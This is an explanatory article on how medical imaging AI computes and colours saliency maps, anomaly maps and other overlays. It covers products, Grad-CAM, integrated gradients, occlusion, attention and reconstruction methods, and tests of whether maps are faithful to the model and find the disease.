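# Saliency Maps and Colour Overlays in Medical Imaging AI: How Far Reviewers Can Rely on Them

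## What a reviewer of medical imaging AI is shown

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms or microscope slides and reports its findings to a clinician. Much of it also marks the image with colour, a line or a box to show which part a finding concerns. Some of these markings are saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the image influenced the model's output. Others mark suspected disease, identify an organ or show a measurement. Makers generally sell the software as an aid, so the clinician decides whether its findings are right. How much the markings help with that decision depends on how the software computes and colours them, and on how the clinician interprets the colours.

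### One radiograph and its screen

A computer stores a chest radiograph as a rectangular grid of numbers, often several million, each giving the brightness of one point. A classifier is a function f that takes the whole grid x and returns a score s = f(x), for instance 0.82 for pneumonia. The function consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, which developers adjust until its scores on thousands of films with known diagnoses agree with those diagnoses. Nothing in this procedure makes the function rely on the features that a radiologist would use. The score also doesn't include a location, so a radiologist who reads "pneumonia, 82%" and can't find any pneumonia doesn't know where to start looking. The coloured overlay is meant to show the radiologist where to look.

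The South Korean company Lunit sells a product of this kind, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. According to *Chest X-ray AI* (2025), Lunit's brochure for the CXR4 version, the software covers eleven findings, such as nodules (small round spots in the lung) and fluid around the lung, plus tuberculosis. It marks the suspicious lesion and gives each abnormal finding a score from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 15, and a hospital can raise it in steps of five up to 45. When the software rates a film as normal with high confidence, the reviewer gets an "N" mark and a prewritten normal report to confirm with one click. The lesion marks appear as heat maps, contours or both, according to Sectra's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR* page. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023), Hong, Hwang and colleagues tested an earlier version that used red for high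 scores and blue for low ones.

The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, had not cleared INSIGHT CXR when that brochure appeared. Lunit's related American product only helps put urgent cases first, and Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage* page describes a single output for the whole case.

ChestView US, from the French company Gleamer, draws labelled boxes on a copy of the X-ray and doesn't use a heat map, according to the clearance summary Gleamer filed with the FDA (2025). A dotted box means the algorithm's confidence passed only the lower of two thresholds, and a solid box means it passed both. A header lists the findings, and a footer gives the number of boxes and the four kinds of finding the software covers. If there are no boxes, the copy is marked "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest).

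In Gleamer's test on 3,884 cases, the software put a dotted or solid box on 83% of the exams that had a nodule, but a solid box on only 48%. A reviewer who habitually skipped dotted boxes would discard about two in five of the software's correct detections. Reviewers may be tempted to skip them because the lower threshold for dotted boxes also raises false alarms from 0.6% to 4.4% of nodule-free exams.

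### What red means

| Display | What it records | What red means |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Estimated influence of each part of the image on the output | This part influenced the score |
| Anomaly map, or lesion-probability map | How abnormal the system finds each part | This part is probably diseased |
| Segmentation | Which pixels belong to a structure | Whatever structure the maker assigned to red |
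| Quantitative map | A measurement at each pixel, such as blood flow | Usually a high value, sometimes a direction |
| Contour | The edge of a region | Nothing by itself, or a confidence level |
| Box | The rough position of a finding | Nothing by itself, or the type of finding |
| Visual summary | Findings and scores for the whole exam | "Abnormal", where the maker uses traffic-light colours |

Red in a segmentation may simply label an organ. *OsiriXGPT*, a paper on an add-on for a scan viewer, includes an MRI scan with the liver in red and the spleen in green, and the red doesn't indicate whether the liver is healthy. The review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes two products that use colour on microscope slides. Paige Prostate's heat maps highlight regions with a high probability of cancer, while a Visiopharm product draws outlines in traffic-light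 colours around possible metastases. Its red outline represents the best balance between catching cancers and avoiding false alarms, so it reflects a choice of threshold as well as the tissue itself.

Quantitative maps are the most varied. Sollmann, Wetscherek and colleagues (2026) review their colour conventions in *Colour maps for representation of quantitative metrics in radiology*. In Doppler ultrasound, shades of red and blue show opposite directions of blood flow. In diffusion tensor imaging, an MRI method that traces nerve fibres, red marks fibres that run left to right. In heart maps of T1, a relaxation time that MRI measures in milliseconds, a diseased heart can measure above or below normal. Against a local normal range of 960 to 1,043 ms, a patient with amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart muscle) measured 1,168 ms and a patient with Anderson-Fabry disease measured 874 ms.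 A scale that uses red for high values would shift only the amyloid heart towards red.

The meaning of a red patch over the lower right lung depends on the type of map. On a saliency map, it means that something in that area influenced the score, and the reviewer should ask whether it is a sensible reason for the score. A film with a low score can also have such a patch, because the map shows what influenced the score, whether high or low. On an anomaly map, the patch means that the software rates the tissue as probably diseased, and the reviewer should look for a lesion. On a blood flow map, it means a high value, which may be healthy, so the reviewer needs the number and the normal range.

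People who work with these displays interpret them differently. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. One radiologist said that the heat map shows "where AI is suspicious", which describes an anomaly map. An AI expert said that it shows "what the AI is looking at", which describes a saliency map. The interviewers presented no common example, so the two may have had different products in mind. The terms are also used loosely in the literature. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) tell radiologists that a warm patch marking where an algorithm detected a nodule is a saliency map. That is true only if the software computed how much each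 part of the image influenced its output. If the colour encodes the detector's own confidence, as in the version that Hong and colleagues tested, the patch is a finding and does not show how the software reached it.

Reviewers also can't tell from the file format alone which kind of heat map they are looking at. The makers of the image viewer Weasis list probability maps, heat maps and perfusion maps as uses of one file type, the parametric map. IHE (2022), a body that writes interoperability standards for hospital software, requires displays to support that type because saliency maps are so common. For lesion probabilities it prefers a segmentation file, which can include a description of what the values mean. Many products, including ChestView, instead send a secondary capture, a flat picture with the marks burned in and no machine-readable meaning. When a heat map is sent this way, reviewers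 have to rely on the legend or the manual to find out which kind it is.

### Plausible maps, shortcuts and automation bias

A map can look right and still misrepresent the model, so Durak and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects the computation the model performed, and plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician expects to see.

Pneumothorax gives an example of both. In this condition, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by putting in a drain. Some models for detecting pneumothorax learned to rely on the drain, which is a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Such a model does well on films of patients who have already been treated but fails on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis. If its saliency map highlights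 the drain, the map is faithful but implausible, and an alert radiologist can spot the shortcut. If the map highlights the edge of the collapsed lung when the score really came from the drain, it is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues regard this second case as arguably more worrying, with good reason, because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

Automation bias is a reader's tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Fatigue and short staffing may make it worse, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). The experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* included a film with real pathology on which the model gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.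 A reader who had spotted the abnormality but switched to the model's answer after seeing that figure would be showing automation bias.

### Three links that can fail

Software computes a saliency map from the model and displays it as a colour overlay, which the reviewer then interprets. Any of these three steps can go wrong even when the other two are done correctly.

A saliency map, such as one from the widely used method Grad-CAM, may not faithfully show what the model relied on. An anomaly map is itself an output of the system, so the question is instead whether the marked tissue is diseased. A correct score does not guarantee a correct location, as one of the AI experts told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong. According to Lunit's clearance summary for its mammogram software, INSIGHT MMG, on file with the FDA (2026), the software reached an AUC of 0.910 on 2,412 mammograms, meaning that it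 scored a cancer case above a cancer-free one about 91% of the time. The figure was 0.817 on a stricter version of the measure, which gives credit for a cancer only if the marked area also overlaps the lesion.

The same map values can produce very different pictures. INSIGHT MMG offers its map in full colour, in a single colour, in greyscale or in a combined form. With a threshold of 15, a region with a score of 14 looks the same as one with a score of 0. Rainbow scales such as jet can suggest an edge where the values barely change. Sollmann and colleagues note that perfusion maps often come without a colour bar, and they reproduce an example showing an ovarian cancer metastasis before and seven days after treatment. The colour over the tumour changes markedly, but without a bar a viewer can't tell how much the measurement fell.

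Reviewers can also misread the numbers beside the map. On its product page for the mammogram software, Lunit warns that a higher score does not mean a worse prognosis, and that a score of 90 is not three times as suspicious as a score of 30. Lunit's chest brochure describes the score as reflecting the probability that a lesion is present, but Hong and colleagues caution that the confidence of such a detection does not properly reflect that probability. A reviewer who takes a score of 60 as a 60% chance of disease may be far from the true figure.

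### What the reviewer has to do with it

To oversee the software, a reviewer must judge each case separately, accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A reviewer who accepts every output adds nothing to the software, which in turn is no help to a reviewer who always rejects its output.

Data from Hong and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the software's correct detections from its false alarms. Five trainee radiologists read 249 emergency chest films with Lunit's marks available. An experienced radiologist, who had CT scans to check against, had judged that 162 of the films showed a significant abnormality. The paper's percentages imply that the software alone correctly identified an abnormality on 137 of those 162 films and raised false alarms on 26 of the other 87. When the trainees had the heat map and outline together, they averaged about 116 correct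 films and nine false alarms. They therefore removed roughly two thirds of the false alarms but lost about 21 correct detections. Five trainees at one hospital are a small sample, and because they never read the films without the software, the study can't show whether it helped them. But the losses fit the view of most people Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed, who believed that clinicians trust such software too little more often than too much.

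The software also misses abnormalities itself. On 25 of the 162 abnormal films it failed to identify any of the key ones. On such films the colour is absent or in the wrong place, and only the radiologist's own reading can catch the error. Several radiologists in the Thai interviews described a routine that allows for such misses. They read the film without the overlay, form a preliminary diagnosis, open the AI result, then go back to the film and compare. The indications for INSIGHT MMG similarly specify that the physician views the output after an initial read. ChestView is cleared for concurrent reading, so its boxes can be on the screen before the reviewer has formed any opinion.

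## How saliency and anomaly maps are computed

Reviewers need to know what an overlay's numbers measure, even if they read the film first. To make a saliency map, software can calculate how sensitive the model's score is to small changes in the image, or it can cover parts of the image and run the model again. Pathology software often colours a slide by attention weights, which are part of the model's calculation. Software can make an anomaly map by comparing the scan with an estimate of how it would look without disease.

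The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes. For one pixel, it is the change in the score per unit of added brightness, for a very small addition. If the gradient is negative, brightening the pixel slightly lowers the score. Training a neural network also requires gradients, so standard software computes them quickly.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of that name, which *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (August 2026) still lists among the most common in radiology. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer of feature maps, where the patterns are complex enough to bear on a diagnosis and the grid still records their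 locations.

The software first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps. It then computes the gradient of the score with respect to every number in every feature map, and averages the gradients of each map into a single weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the model's raw score for one finding, before the model converts it to a probability. Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the gradient for that number, Σᵢⱼ adds up all the cells, and Z is how many cells there are. The weight wₖ is therefore the average effect of pattern k on the score. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

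L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

L is the saliency map. Take a toy network with two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid:

| Cell | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | Weighted sum | Map L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |

The gradients for A¹ average 0.5 and those for A² average −0.5, and these averages are the weights. In the top right cell the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the bottom right cell it is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which becomes zero because it is negative.

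Averaging can mislead even in this small example. If the software multiplied each number in the top right cell by its own gradient, it would get 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.1. By this calculation, the features in the cell lowered the score slightly, but the map shows the cell as mildly positive.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because such cells probably belong to some other category. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. But the step also hides evidence against a finding from doctors. A blank area may have lowered the pneumonia score or had no effect on it.

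The map is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks that gave a 14×14 grid. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each cell of such a grid would be 2.5 cm across. Software enlarges the grid to fit the film, which makes the patch look smooth but adds no detail.

The map also depends on which layer it is taken from. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) took activation maps from the last two convolutional layers of a model for detecting spinal fractures. The earlier layer's map highlighted more focused anatomical landmarks. The researchers knew of no evidence for the usual preference for the deepest layer, though Selvaraju and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM became worse at distinguishing categories at shallower layers. The map depends on the CAM variant too. Eigen-CAM, for example, doesn't use gradients for a specific finding, so its map can't show why the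 pneumonia score differed from the nodule score.

A reviewer may conclude from a high Grad-CAM value that the surrounding area contains patterns that tended to raise the score for the finding in question. If the corner of the film has a high value for pneumonia, for example, the reviewer has reason to ask why the score would depend on that area. However, a reviewer cannot tell from the value alone whether the tissue is diseased or which structure within the area mattered.

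### Integrated gradients

Gradients have a blind spot. Suppose a score rises with the brightness x of a single pixel until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1 however bright the pixel gets. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although this pixel is the only reason for the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline image that stands for the absence of any finding, often plain black, and blends it step by step into the real image. The software collects the gradients along the way:

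IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The brightness of pixel i is xᵢ in the scan and bᵢ in the baseline. The number t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the scan), and b + t(x − b) is the blended image at t. The integral is the average gradient of the score f over the path. In the one-pixel example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between the scan and the baseline, gives the pixel an importance of 1, which is the entire score.

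Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the pixel values from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(b), the score of the scan minus the score of the baseline. They call this property completeness. If a scan scores 0.82 and a black baseline image scores 0.02, the pixel values sum to 0.80. Software can only approximate the integral, using images blended between the baseline and the scan, and 20 to 300 of these were usually enough to come within 5%. Developers can check the approximation by comparing the sum with the difference in scores, and add more blended images if the gap is too large.

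A pixel's value is thus its share of the difference in score, and the share can be negative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, colouring pixels green if they raised the score and red if they lowered it. In their example, the rims of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, so they inferred that the network relied on the boundaries.

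Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the smaller input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, a rule from economics for sharing costs, splits it equally. Both divisions add up to the full score, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

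In medical imaging, the choice of baseline can hide important findings. A pixel with the same brightness in the scan and the baseline gets a value of exactly zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but would get no importance if the baseline were also zero. Air looks dark on a chest film, so a black baseline gives little or no importance to the darkest part of a pneumothorax. A white baseline has the same problem with bright tissue, and using a blurred copy of the scan as the baseline favours edges and fine texture.

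Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, measured how much the choice of baseline changes the map. They kept the classifier and the attribution method fixed and recorded how much of the total importance fell outside the area that annotators had marked as diseased. On brain MRI, the share was 65% with a black baseline, 84% with a white one, and about 60% with a healthy-looking version of each patient's own scan, produced by a generative model. On chest X-rays, the share was 92% with the black baseline and still 85% with the best of the healthy versions.

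Geiger and colleagues conclude that healthy versions of an image make better baselines. The case for them is good, since doctors can use a comparison with the same patient without the disease. But the overlap figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness, since the classifier may have relied on something outside the marked area.

A high value in integrated gradients therefore means that the pixel accounts for a large part of the difference between the model's score for this scan and its score for the chosen baseline. A reviewer who doesn't know the baseline can't fully interpret the value.

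### Occlusion

Occlusion is older and needs no calculus. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The value for a patch p is the drop in score when the software covers it:

Mₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

If the cancer score falls from 0.80 to 0.35 when a grey block hides one nodule, the nodule's value on the map is 0.45. A negative value means hiding the area raised the score.

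Occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so in principle a hospital could apply it to a commercial product whose maker keeps its inner workings secret. However, it can take a lot of computing time. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a CT volume 128 points wide in each direction and a covering block four points wide. Moving the block four points at a time produces a 32×32×32 map, which requires 32,768 runs of the model for one scan. Related methods cover many regions at once. LIME, which the radiology review describes as widely used in 2026, hides different combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores.

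An occlusion value measures how much the model's score drops when a particular region is covered with a particular filler. If covering a chest drain sharply lowers the pneumothorax score, that is strong evidence that the model is using the drain as a shortcut.

The grey block used to cover part of the image is the weak point, because nothing like it occurs in a lung. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that blacking out part of a microscope slide creates an artefact unlike any tissue and distorts the map. Some of the drop in the model's score may therefore come from the unfamiliar block and not from the loss of what it covers. Low values on the map are even harder to interpret. If a film shows two nodules and either is enough for a high score, covering one of them does not change the score, so both get low values.

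An occlusion map also leaves the reviewer to work out what the important region contains. Gandomkar and colleagues showed maps for 20 lung CT cases to 36 radiologists and asked them to describe what they saw. The radiologists agreed on the basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", in only 5 of the 41 areas they had marked. They had been told that blue to red meant a low to high probability of abnormality, but the map recorded changes in the model's malignancy score. This may have contributed to the disagreement.

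### Attention maps in pathology

A scanned microscope slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Pathology software therefore cuts the slide into patches, often with no more guidance in training than the diagnosis for the whole slide. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a way to combine the patches that also yields a heat map. A network turns each patch k into a list of numbers hₖ that describes it. The model then computes a relevance number uₖ for the patch, converts it into an attention weight aₖ, and takes a weighted average of the descriptions:

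uₖ = q · tanh(Vhₖ)

aₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

The model learns V, a grid of numbers, and q, a list of numbers, during training. The function tanh maps each value into the range from −1 to 1. The exponential function makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum over all patches j makes the weights add up to 1. The average z describes the whole slide, and a last step turns it into a score.

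An attention weight is one patch's share of this average, not the probability that the patch contains cancer. The weights add up to 1 even on a healthy slide, so some patch always has the highest weight. If 10,000 tumour patches share the attention equally, each gets a weight of 0.0001.

The weight doesn't show the direction of the effect either. Suppose the last step is a simple sum, and each patch contributes its weight times its strength, a number for how strongly its description points to cancer. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a strength of −1 contributes −0.6, and another with a weight of 0.3 and a strength of 4 contributes 1.2. The attention map shows only the weights, so it is hottest over the patch that lowered the cancer score. Ilse and colleagues described attention only as a proxy for a score per patch.

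Researchers still routinely use attention maps. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 within each slide and has pathologists review the result, but treats it as qualitative evidence. Other recent work is more critical. According to *ReaMIL* (2026), patches with high attention can be redundant or partly spurious, and they are not guaranteed to be sufficient for the prediction on their own. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention methods fail all three of its criteria for good evidence, which include sufficiency and necessity. Both papers propose replacements, which is a reason to stress the faults, but the arithmetic above shows that the faults are possible.

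A reviewer can safely conclude from a high attention weight that the patch contributed a large share of the model's description of the slide. That makes the patch a reasonable place for a pathologist to look first. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether it raised or lowered the cancer score.

### Anomaly maps from reconstruction

A network can learn to draw anomaly maps from scans on which experts have outlined the disease. Such outlines are expensive, and a network that has seen only tumours may miss a stroke. Reconstruction avoids the outlines. Developers train a generative model on scans of healthy people only, so that it learns to compress and redraw healthy anatomy. Given a scan with a tumour, the model should redraw the brain without it, and subtraction should leave the tumour:

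r = x − x̂

In this formula, x is the scan, x̂ (read "x hat") is the reconstruction, and r is the anomaly map. *VariaFlow* (2026) describes reconstruction as still the dominant approach for brain MRI.

To see why healthy tissue can light up as well, split the scan into two parts, x = h + d, where h is how this patient's brain would look without the disease and d is the change the disease has made. Then

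r = d + (h − x̂)

The map shows both the disease and the model's errors in reconstructing healthy brain tissue. Suppose a lesion raises the brightness of some tissue from 100 to 140. A perfect reconstruction would return it to 100, and the map would show the difference, 40. Elsewhere, a healthy fold has a brightness of 120, but the model blurs it and reconstructs it at 90, so the map shows 30. A more powerful model might reconstruct the fold correctly but also reproduce most of the lesion, at 130. The map would then show only 10 over the lesion, and the reviewer may miss it.

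Better reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably make a better anomaly map. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of work since 2018, found a trade-off across the field. Forcing the model to change more of the image produces false alarms in healthy tissue, while letting it copy the image more faithfully leads to missed abnormalities. The review also cites a result showing that detection could degrade significantly when 3% of the scans in a supposedly healthy training set were diseased.

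Developers try to correct for errors they can predict. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) uses a set of healthy scans to find the residual's average μ and usual spread σ at each point, then converts each residual r in a new scan to (r − μ)/σ. If μ is 0 at both the blurred fold and the lesion, but σ is 15 at the fold and 5 at the lesion, the fold's value drops from 30 to 2 and the lesion's from 40 to 8. *VariaFlow* produces several reconstructions of each scan and reduces the value wherever they differ from one another.

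Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six anomaly-detection methods on about 3,000 healthy scans for each of two common types of MRI. Some methods reconstruct the image, while others compare its features with those of healthy scans. The researchers compared the marked areas with experts' outlines using the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 depending on the method, disease and type of scan. Scores were lowest for small and faint lesions. All six methods also raised more false alarms in older healthy people, probably because the brain changes with age. False alarms also varied between sets of healthy scans from different sources.

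A high value on an anomaly map means that the tissue differs from what the model learned as healthy. That is a reason to look at it, but the cause may be disease, age, an unusual but harmless fold, a different scanner or a bad reconstruction. In fetal scans, healthy anatomy also changes from week to week, and *Simple Baselines for Fetal Brain Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that reconstruction includes no check of whether a structure is right for its stage of development.

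### Boxes that a language model writes

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer as text. Innani and colleagues include draft reports and written rationales from such models among the outputs of pathology software. These models can also learn to write a location, such as "nodule in the right upper lobe" followed by four numbers that give the corners of a box. The viewing software then draws the box on the image.

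The model generates the box's four coordinates the same way it generates words, one piece at a time, each depending on the image and the text so far. No step measures how much the boxed area influenced the word "nodule". If the model has already written "nodule" by mistake, the coordinates that follow can still form a convincing box. The box's position is part of the model's answer and may be right or wrong, and the same is true of a written explanation such as "because of the irregular margin".

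The reviewer can therefore conclude from a box like this only that the model has reported a finding there, and should check it as they would a colleague's arrow on a film. To learn what influenced the word "nodule", developers would have to compute a saliency map for that word, and the area it highlights may lie outside the box. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for image captions in 2016, since Grad-CAM works with the score of a word as well as the score of a diagnosis.

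### Why two methods disagree on the same image

Suppose a chest film shows two nodules, and one clear nodule is enough for the model to give the full score of 1. If a and b are the evidence from the two nodules, the score is f = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 on this film.

The gradient at the film itself is zero for both nodules, because a slight change to either leaves the score at 1. A Grad-CAM map built on these gradients would be blank. Occluding one nodule at a time also gives zero for each, because the other keeps the score at 1, but a block large enough to cover both gives 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline without nodules gives each nodule 0.5. These results are all correct, and they differ because each method measures the effect of a different change to the image.

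Real maps also differ for more mundane reasons. Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid with no negative values, while integrated gradients gives every pixel a signed value. The occlusion filler and the baseline image both represent "nothing there", and developers may choose them differently. A strong response inside the network can also have little effect on its output. In one photograph tested by Zeiler and Fergus, the strongest feature map in the top layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's score depended most on the wheel.

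Small differences between maps are therefore normal. The radiology review gives an example of a worrying difference, in which one method highlights a lung mass and another highlights the edge of the image. It advises against trusting whichever map fits the reviewer's impression, because the map can then only confirm what the reviewer already believed. It recommends consulting the validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the film without deferring to either map.

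## Testing whether a map reflects the model and finds the disease

When two maps of the same film disagree, nobody can tell by looking which one to believe, so researchers test them. A faithfulness test checks whether a map reflects what the model computed, and a localisation test checks whether it covers the disease an expert outlined. A map can pass either test and fail the other, so a good localisation score does not prove that the map explains the model.

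Many papers have skipped both tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a count of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, and only one formally measured how good the explanations were.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains a model, it should change when the model changes. They took a trained network and replaced its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. They began at the output and worked back layer by layer until nothing learned was left. At each step they recomputed the map and measured its similarity to the original. One of their measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure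 in common.

They also shuffled the labels (the correct answers) among the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes gradients but discards the negative ones on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. These maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without using any model.

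Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the experiment, the ranking of the signed values lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for much longer. To see why, suppose a model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. With a black baseline, each pixel's value on the map is its brightness times its weight. Three pixels with brightness 0, 5 and 10 and weights 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 get the values 0, 1 and −1. With random weights of −0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, they get 0, −1.5 and 1. The two nonzero values have switched sign, but the dark pixel is still blank and the bright ones still stand out. A display that colours only the size of the values would look nearly the same.

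### Objections to the randomisation test

These experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this choice distorted the results. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit just as a trained one does. Two similar maps would then both be correct, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method.

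To check this, they designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should differ. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so both methods passed.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that sanity-check results also depend on how the tester randomises the model's weights.

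These objections don't undermine the test's basic logic. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. They argue that the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Chest X-rays give some support to the objection. Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, repeated the weight test on models for pneumothorax and pneumonia in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; journal version 2021). Guided backpropagation passed on both, and plain gradients failed on pneumothorax, the reverse of the 2018 result. A chest film shows many structures besides the lesion, so it is more like the paired photographs than a lone digit. Arun and colleagues also used a different pass mark, requiring the maps before and after randomisation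 to be less alike, on average, than maps of two randomly chosen films.

Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and a method that passes on photographs may not pass on radiographs. A failure is more informative, but a tester should first check whether the trained and untrained networks had any reason to differ on that task.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

Other faithfulness tests leave the model alone and change the image. In a deletion test, the software removes the regions that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the model's score as it goes. If the map is faithful, the score should collapse early. Suppose two maps of one film rank its four quarters differently:

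| Share of the film removed | Score, following map A | Score, following map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Testers usually summarise each column by the area under its curve, which is 0.275 for map A and 0.55 for map B. Lower is better, so map A has the better score. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked regions first, and a higher area is better.

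In both tests, as with occlusion maps, the score may fall just because the altered film looks unfamiliar to the model. The tests also favour methods that remove parts of the image, because those methods already measure roughly what the tests measure.

Comparing maps with random masks is a useful check. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 study of brain MRI and chest X-rays, scored maps by how the model's confidence recovered as the software restored highlighted regions. Random masks sometimes scored higher than established methods. Either those methods' maps were no better than chance or the score was a poor measure, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out that such metrics, like the maps, are often based on intuition. They propose checking the metrics for reliability with methods from psychological testing.

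Some recent studies combine several tests. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) reports deletion, insertion and weight randomisation results for 47 patients, along with the share of each map's total that falls inside the lesion. It compares that share with the lesion's size, which is a sensible baseline because an uninformative map would still put about 2% of its total inside a lesion that fills 2% of the image. The paper also states that good results on these measures are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

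### Scoring a map against an expert's outline

Localisation tests need an outline or box from a radiologist. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the area that they cover between them:

IoU = area of overlap / area of both together

If the lesion covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 100, 50 of them inside the lesion, the two areas together cover 150 pixels. The IoU is therefore 50/150, or 0.33. The Dice score for the same pair is 0.5, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

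Saliency maps have graded values, so the tester must choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and the IoU depends on that choice. IoU also penalises coarse maps heavily. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a 2024 study of drowning diagnosis from post-mortem CT, one network's maps typically covered everything the annotators had marked, but the median IoU was only 0.14 because about 86% of the highlighted area lay outside the annotations.

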